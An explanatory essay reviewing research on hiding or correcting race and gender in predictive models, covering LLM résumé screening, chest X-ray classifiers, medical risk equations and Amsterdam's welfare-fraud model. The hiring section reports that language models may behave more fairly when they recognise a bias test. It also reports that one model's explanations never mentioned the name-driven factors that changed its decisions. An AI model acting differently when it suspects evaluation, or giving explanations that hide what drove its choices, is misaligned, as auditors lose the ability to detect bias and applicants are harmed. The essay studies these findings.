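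In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in names, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version. On average, the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, depending on the model and the type of recruiter it was told to imitate.

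Keita and colleagues then swapped the descriptions between the male and female versions of 300 résumés and tested four models, each in two recruiter roles. The descriptions associated with men raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, whether the name was male or female, while a male name and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the name and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, so anonymisation would have left the rest.

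Some of the remaining gap in a real hiring process may come from qualifications that an employer can lawfully consider. *PopResume* (2026) provides a dataset of résumés, based on US population statistics, that researchers can use to separate these differences from those that arise through a name or address.

### Whom current models favour

When only the name differs, recent models usually show a small gap or none, and most of the gaps favour Black and female applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. For each model, the study compared 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants with identical qualifications, and twice as many pairs of men and women. The table shows some of the results, with positive figures where the model called back more White or male applicants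 and negative figures where it called back more Black or female ones.

| Model | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by slightly more than the 1.6 points found among human recruiters in a large field experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White or male applicants. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black applicants the most, by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models to behave well may explain the reversal. But they tested only one model from 2023, which is little evidence about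 that generation.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less difference between groups in newer models. They tested five, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black and White applicants' chances of being shortlisted differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

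Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a fairness or bias test. To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed the names among applications of different quality. The models then identified it as a fairness or bias test only 2% of the time, but still showed no detectable racial preference in hiring. They slightly favoured whoever was listed first. These results apply only to names, so they don't contradict the findings from Singapore.

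The wording of the job advertisement can also affect how models score applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when an advertisement used words associated with assertiveness, and gave non-White applicants lower scores when it contained coded exclusionary language. These effects depended mainly on a label stating the applicant's group, which anonymisation would remove.

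### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

A model can also pass a simple test and then show bias when the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. With simple prompts, the four open-weight models they tested had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points.

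The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black and female applicants. Meta's description included passages about diversity, but deleting them made little difference.

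Asking for a short explanation before each decision removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of applicants. An employer reading the explanations would miss the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

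Karvonen and Marks also tested a cue that anonymisation would normally leave in place. They removed the identifying details from résumés and added membership of an alumni technology network at one of four colleges. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly white. The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. Changing the models' representation of race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was involved, although prestige could explain part of a difference between colleges.

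### Editing race and gender inside the model

To make that change, Karvonen and Marks used a form of concept erasure. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a list of numbers. They ran the models on invented hiring and lending scenarios, and calculated the average difference between these lists for Black and White people and for men and women. This gave them one direction for race and one for gender in each layer. When a model then read a résumé, they changed each list v to

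v − (v · u − b)u

for both directions. Here u is the direction, with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. Every résumé therefore ends up at the same neutral point between the groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues had moved words to zero instead, but doing this badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

Before the edit, the gaps in interview rates were as large as 7.6 points in the college test and another test with a highly selective job at General Motors. After it, they were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions used in the edit came from scenarios that stated race or implied it through names, but the edit also worked when the only cue was a college. The models were not retrained afterwards, which may have helped, because in the *LEACE* experiment on biographies, refitting the classifier after erasure brought back much of the gap.

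The table shows the effect on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on the share of applicants the models accepted in the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

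Three of the models lost little general ability, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this increase seems too large for that explanation. If two groups are equally large, raising one group's acceptance rate to match the other's increases the overall rate by half the gap. The largest gap they reported for any combination of model, context and instruction was 15 points, which would explain an increase of only 7.5. An employer using such an edit would need to check whether the overall acceptance rate has changed, as well as whether the gap has closed.

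The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so employers can apply it to open-weight models but not to GPT, Claude or Gemini, unless the developers apply it for them. Karvonen and Marks also tested it only for Black and White applicants and for men and women. An employer in Singapore, for example, would have to find and test new directions for Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants.

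## Chest X-rays: a proxy that nobody can locate

A chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values, with no names, pronouns or hobbies to delete. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from one, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that neural networks can. They trained networks on chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 at the hospital that supplied the training images, and 0.96 to 0.98 at the other two. Networks trained on chest CT scans reached 0.96, and those trained on mammograms reached 0.81.

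### The search for the source

Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations by measuring how well a suspected trait predicted race without the image, and by checking whether a network could still recognise race when that trait was removed or could not help.

| Suspected source | AUC from the trait alone | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 among patients of similar body mass |
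| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 from mammograms |
| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 among patients with no finding |
| Bone and tissue brightness | 0.50 | 0.94–0.96 with the brightest areas clipped |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | Above 0.95 |

The results do not fully rule out disease or bone as proxies. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with an equal mix of diseases, its AUC for race was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute to the prediction, or balancing the data may have left too few images. They also could not check whether clipping the brightest areas had removed all the bone. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays to see what changed a classifier's prediction, and linked race to how clearly the ribs, shoulder blades and spine stood out. Bone may be one of several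 clues that a network can use, but not a necessary one.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the part of the image that contained the information. They divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and networks could predict race from most single squares almost as well as from the whole image. They did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best with both. Covering the areas a network seemed to rely on most lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher.

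Filters didn't isolate the source either. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks could still predict race after low-pass filtering until the image was visibly ruined. They could also predict it after high-pass filtering so strong that the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. Networks did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels.

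This is an extreme case of redundant encoding. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it could be impossible to make a medical imaging model "colorblind". They recommended that hospitals record patients' race and use it to check models for unequal results.

### How the image was taken

Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take X-rays. For example, staff often X-ray very ill patients from the front with a portable machine, and other patients from behind. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter which found that technical settings such as this view contribute a lot to race detection. It also cites evidence that a classifier can predict race just from how many pixels have each shade of grey. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between sets of medical images in words,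 attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors.

A study of heart ultrasound videos supports this account. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex at new hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and often could not predict it at new hospitals. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

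These findings weaken Gichoya and colleagues' claim that race detection does not depend on differences in how patients are imaged. Their networks could recognise race even when trained only on images from one machine or one hospital, but staff can use different views and settings on the same machine. However, the newer work has not found a single factor that developers could remove to hide race.

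Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping X-rays to the lungs. They trained networks to diagnose disease on the Boston images, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the networks' internal numbers. Without cropping, its AUC was 0.64, so a network trained for diagnosis may retain much less information about race than the image contains. Cropping made no difference in Boston. At Stanford it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

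Cropping did not reliably make diagnosis more equal. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford, but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

### Whether the diagnosis depends on race

An earlier study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that diagnostic models wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. This finding was partly why Gichoya and colleagues were concerned. They inferred that models appear to use race to produce these differences, but they did not test this.

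A network can reveal race without using it to make a diagnosis. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) that if a disease is more common in one group, a network that records only signs of the disease will also reveal something about which group a patient belongs to. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, chest X-rays revealed gender almost perfectly, but the gap in true positive rates between genders was only 0.01 until the researchers falsified the labels.

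To show that race affects a model's diagnosis, researchers need to find that the model has retained information about race and that removing it changes the output. They also need to compare errors between groups whose members are similar in age and health. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled their test patients to make the racial groups more alike, and some of the differences in error rates shrank.

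In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how removing race from image models' internal numbers affects diagnosis. They used 230,697 X-rays from Boston and six existing models that had not been trained on them. A linear classifier could distinguish Black from white patients using the models' internal numbers, with an average AUC of 0.83. Kim and colleagues then subtracted the part of those numbers that a linear formula could predict from race, and retrained the classifiers that diagnosed ten conditions. The average AUC for diagnosis fell by 0.0015. Removing heart failure in the same way lowered it by 0.018, even though heart failure was harder to detect than race.

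Removing race also barely changed the difference in diagnostic AUC between four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. The diagnoses therefore hardly depended on the part of the racial signal that a linear classifier can use. But as with word vectors, a neural network could still recover race after the linear removal, with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic model might use the remaining signal.

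### Fairness gains that did not transfer

Researchers can also train many models and check whether those that retain more demographic information have larger gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposed this approach, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to thousands of models.

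Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on a Boston collection of 357,167 chest X-rays. The networks predicted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no finding. The team then tested the networks on five other collections, from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi.

Their main error measure was the share of ill patients whose illness a model missed. This is the false negative rate for the three conditions and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a positive prediction means the patient is healthy. They compared Black with white patients, women with men, people over 80 with adults under 40, and Black women with white men. Some gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

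Models that retained more information about an attribute generally had larger gaps. The table shows the correlations that Yang and colleagues reported for Boston.

| Prediction | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

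These correlations are much stronger than the near-zero ones Shen and colleagues found for text. They still don't prove that the encoding caused the gaps, because a training setting could have affected both.

On X-rays from Boston, ordinary networks had a 20-point gap between age groups in how often they missed an enlarged heart. Yang and colleagues closed this gap, with a similar AUC, by giving more weight to the group with the worst results or by training against an adversary. But when networks predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning that the reliability of their risk estimates differed more between groups.

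A network's overall accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of prediction and attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98. It was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in five, which means that in those five the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

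The same thing could happen in the other direction. A network trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, it wrongly classed ill women as healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men. Its accuracy fell for both sexes, but much more for women.

Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so the evidence on whether racial fairness transfers comes from just two hospitals.

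Removing demographic information still helped on average. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, prediction and attribute, Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps when they chose the network that retained the least demographic information than when they chose the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training did best of the six training methods. The article gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but 42 results could not produce values that small. These values seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, so they make the finding look more certain than it is.

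A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will be fair to its patients just because the developer found it fair elsewhere. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. Yang and colleagues also want regular checks after a model enters use, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test clinical models on outside data.

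### Complete removal and shared cut-offs

Parikh and colleagues argue that developers should not try to remove all demographic information when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If a model's internal numbers contain no information about the group, it must flag the same share of both, say 20%. Its error rate in each group is then at least 10%, the difference between the share it flags and the share who are ill. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 20%.

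They tested this on X-rays using sex instead of race, after deleting half of the women with the disease from the data. The strongest removal lowered the AUC for predicting sex from 0.98 to 0.62 for fluid in the lungs and 0.64 for an enlarged heart. The gap in error rates between men and women fell from 10 points to 5 for fluid in the lungs and from 9 to 5 for an enlarged heart. But average predicted risk differed from the actual rate of disease by different amounts for men and women, and that gap rose from 1 point to 10 for fluid in the lungs and 7 for an enlarged heart.

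Removing sex separately among patients with and without the disease, much as He and colleagues proposed, worked better. It reduced the gaps in error rates to 2 points and 1 point, and the gaps in average risk were 7 and 5 points. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies did not come from complete removal, because most methods leave some of the information in place. Incomplete removal could also explain why adversarial training helped in Yang and colleagues' tests.

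Some gaps may be fixable without retraining. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from Boston and Stanford. Within each hospital, it found no significant difference between racial groups in how well a model ranked ill patients above healthy ones. But each model used the same cut-off for everyone, which produced more false alarms for some groups than for others. In Boston, the group with the most false alarms typically had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the condition than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the difference was typically 6.

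Training the image models on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group did not change this pattern. It appeared even with an image model that had random weights. Differences in ranking may still exist, since the Boston test would usually have missed an AUC difference smaller than about 0.08.

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest checking the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. Lotter set separate cut-offs for X-rays taken from the front and from behind, which reduced a racial gap in missed illness without needing to know the patient's race.

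## Medical scores: a wrong target, and race taken out of equations

The chest X-ray models were trained to predict disease, but many US health systems choose patients for extra care with a score that predicts spending. The extra care comes from care-management programs, which give people with complex needs more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, scores of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year.

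*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The score was based on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically referred patients in the top 3% to its program and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

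Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The label was a patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the score predicted this about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

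Two invented patients, one white and one Black, each have four chronic conditions and need the same care. The white patient sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the Black patient has trouble getting appointments and costs $8,200. Their earlier claims show the same difference, so the model predicts both costs correctly. If the program takes people with a predicted cost of at least $9,500, only the white patient gets in. If each further condition adds $1,800, the Black patient would need a fifth condition to match the white patient's score.

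Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. That often-quoted figure comes from the simulated swap, not from a retrained model.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data without using race. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

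| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which is preferable if the program is meant to help sick people.

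The score's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The new label partly measures illness, so some of this improvement was to be expected. Comparing blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more independent test.

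### Why deleting inputs would not have worked

The model's inputs did not include race. Its developers could have looked for proxies, but illness was a proxy for race at this hospital, where Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.20. If the developers had removed every trace of race from the inputs, the model would have selected both groups at the same rate. Black patients would then have made up about 12% of those selected, their share of the sample, down from 17.7% under the biased score.

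Training with race and then neutralising it, as Yang and Dobbie did with bail data, would probably have changed little. The inputs included past costs, which already reflected the lower spending on Black patients, so including race would have added almost nothing to the prediction.

Deleting past costs and keeping the diagnoses is more promising. Two patients with the same recorded illnesses would then get the same score, which might well reduce the bias. But deleting inputs doesn't change what the model is trained to predict. It would still weight each illness by what insurers spend on it, so people with undertreated conditions would rank too low.

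Doctors did not make up for the wrong label either. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

### Race in the kidney equation

The formula for estimating kidney function explicitly included race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 millilitres per minute counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

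The standard US equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. For a man with a creatinine level, Scr, above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

GFR = 141 × (Scr / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 would get a kidney function estimate of 17.8 if he was white and 20.6 if he was Black. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start earning time on the transplant waiting list only when their estimate falls to 20, so the Black man had to get sicker before he could start, while the white man could start at once.

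The multiplier was based on earlier studies that had found higher average creatinine levels in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the multiplier dates from a 1999 equation and relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared two ways of removing race from the equation. The first drops the multiplier and leaves the rest of the equation alone, as some hospitals had already done. The second refits the equation without race. For the refit, they used the same data as in 2009, from 8,254 people, 31.5% of them Black, and again used least squares to relate the logarithm of measured GFR to creatinine, age and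 sex. The refitted equation gives the 60-year-old an estimate of 19.2 whatever his race.

They then checked each equation against measured GFR in 4,050 other people. In the table, a positive error means the equation made kidneys look healthier than they were. The last row adds cystatin C, a protein that also builds up in the blood when kidneys fail.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, others | Difference between groups |
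|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |

Removing race from the creatinine equation more than doubled the difference in error between Black and non-Black people and reversed its direction. Dropping the race multiplier amounts to neutralising race by treating everyone as non-Black, while refitting the equation without race produces a blind model. Both methods leave the same difference in error because creatinine, age and sex are poor proxies for race, so refitting mostly spread the average adjustment over everyone.

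Adding cystatin C solved most of the problem by improving the measurement. A later meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations using both creatinine and cystatin C had the same average error, 1.8, for Black and non-Black people, although the estimate for Black people was very uncertain.

### Diagnoses and transplants after the change

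In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology recommended the refitted creatinine equation for US laboratories. The federation of European laboratories instead kept the 2009 equation without the multiplier, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes.

Using health surveys from 1999 to 2002, Inker and colleagues projected that the refitted equation would raise the share of Black US adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, or about 600,000 more people. Among other adults, the share would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, or about 3 million fewer people. An earlier diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but a GFR estimate that is too low can rule out drugs that a patient could safely take.

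The effects on transplants are better documented. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned equations that include race in July 2022. The ban helped new patients but did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* took effect in January 2023. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, hospitals must show that a patient's estimated kidney function was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or lower without it. The patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

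A study led by Rohan Khazanchi, summarised by HealthDay (2026), followed 181,314 transplant candidates. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 people received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, the same pace as the rate for other candidates. The policy did not significantly change the number of transplants other candidates received.

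The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by June 2025, 7,484 of those credited had received a kidney. Some of them would have received one anyway. Fewer than a third of Black candidates got any credit, which surprised Khazanchi. Some of the others may not have been diagnosed until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Some hospitals may also have lacked the staff to search old records from other health systems.

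OPTN also found that the share of Black candidates who received a transplant before needing dialysis rose from 11.7% to 13.9% after the change in equations.

### Predicting whether cancer will return

Taking race out of the kidney equation helped Black patients get transplants sooner, but taking it out of a cancer model can make doctors miss more of the patients who need attention. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 4,230 people in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

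Khor and colleagues built four models to predict recurrence, which doctors could use to decide how closely to monitor each patient:

- The blind model left out race and ethnicity.
- The aware model included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model let every predictor have a different effect in each group.
- The separate models were fitted to each group on its own.

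A predicted risk of 5% or more counted as high. This cut-off is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The table shows the share of recurrences that each model missed, and the share of patients without a recurrence whom it flagged as high-risk. "Asian" includes Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

| Model | Error | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Largest gap, points |
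|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Missed | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.9 |
| Aware | Missed | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.6 |
| Interaction | Missed | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 2.6 |
| Separate | Missed | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 1.2 |
| Blind | False alarm | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% | 5.6 |
| Aware | False alarm | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 17.8 |
| Interaction | False alarm | 63.7% | 64.6% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 18.9 |
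| Separate | False alarm | 61.6% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 70.6% | 24.1 |

The race-blind model missed far more recurrences among minority patients than among white patients. It also underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimated it for low-risk Black patients. Including race largely fixed this. Khor and colleagues concluded that simply omitting race can make a model less fair.

The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The blind model had the smallest gap in false alarms. It also had a higher net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model finds against its false alarms, for both white and Black patients. Including race barely changed the overall share of missed recurrences (7.2% without it, 7.3% with it), so the aware model mostly moved the misses from minority patients to white ones. The separate models closed the gap partly by missing more of white patients'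 recurrences (8.4% instead of 3.1%), and they did no better for Black patients.

The numbers are also small. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 8.3% to 7.0% represents roughly one person.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* provides clearer evidence from a model that guides screening decisions. With race included, the model's predictions matched the actual rates of advanced cancer among Black and Asian women. When researchers removed race and ethnicity, the predictions fell to 61% of the actual rate for Black women and rose to 128% for Asian women. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share whom the model had classed as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%.

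### Does race correct an error or introduce one?

Before deleting race from a medical model, a developer can check whether race corrects an error in the other data or introduces one. The developer compares predictions made with and without race against an outcome that is equally reliable for every group. Race corrected a large error in the breast cancer model but overcorrected in the kidney equation, turning an underestimate of 7.1 for Black patients into an overestimate of 3.7. The check depends on a good outcome measure, since the care-management model would have passed if its manufacturer had used cost as the outcome.

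Including race in an equation can correct errors when other data are less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) uses data from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know. Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease over the next ten years.

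A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants. Presumably many Black participants with affected relatives had not reported them, so the lack of a recorded family history was weaker evidence of low risk. A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and Zink and colleagues found that it underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. When they added race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. The model ranked Black participants by risk hardly better than before, with an AUC of 0.611 instead of 0.608, so the benefit came almost entirely from raising the predicted risk of Black participants as a group.

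Critics of race-based medicine, such as Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, object that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that such adjustments can push Black patients into lower risk categories and deny them care. The kidney multiplier is their strongest example. Other critics worry that putting race in a formula makes a social category look biological. A small Brazilian study, *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, supports this concern. It tested the kidney equations on 100 people, 61 of them African Brazilians, and concluded that no adjustment was necessary. The American multiplier may therefore have described the people in a few US studies better than Black people in general.

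A race adjustment is also crude. In Zink and colleagues' model, a Black patient who knows that no relative had colorectal cancer gets the same increase in predicted risk as one who doesn't know their family history. Zink and colleagues accept that adjustments can do harm, and that they may not help if a model has too little data or a biased label. They see adjustment as a way to cope with current medical records, and want better records in the long run. Critics and defenders of adjustment could probably agree on that goal, because a direct measurement can make the adjustment unnecessary, as cystatin C largely does in estimates of kidney function. Until such a measurement is available, deleting race from a cancer model could mean that fewer Black patients are offered screening.

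## Amsterdam's welfare model: retrained on reweighted data, then biased the other way

To correct Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, Amsterdam reweighted the training data so that some records counted more than others. The city then ran the retrained model on real applicants.

The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to do better, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results. Both come from a joint investigation by journalists who obtained the model from the city.

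### A model without nationality or postcodes

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first check, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

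Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, number of registered addresses and whether they had received benefits before. It was a blind model, because the developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also avoided obvious proxies such as postcode. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

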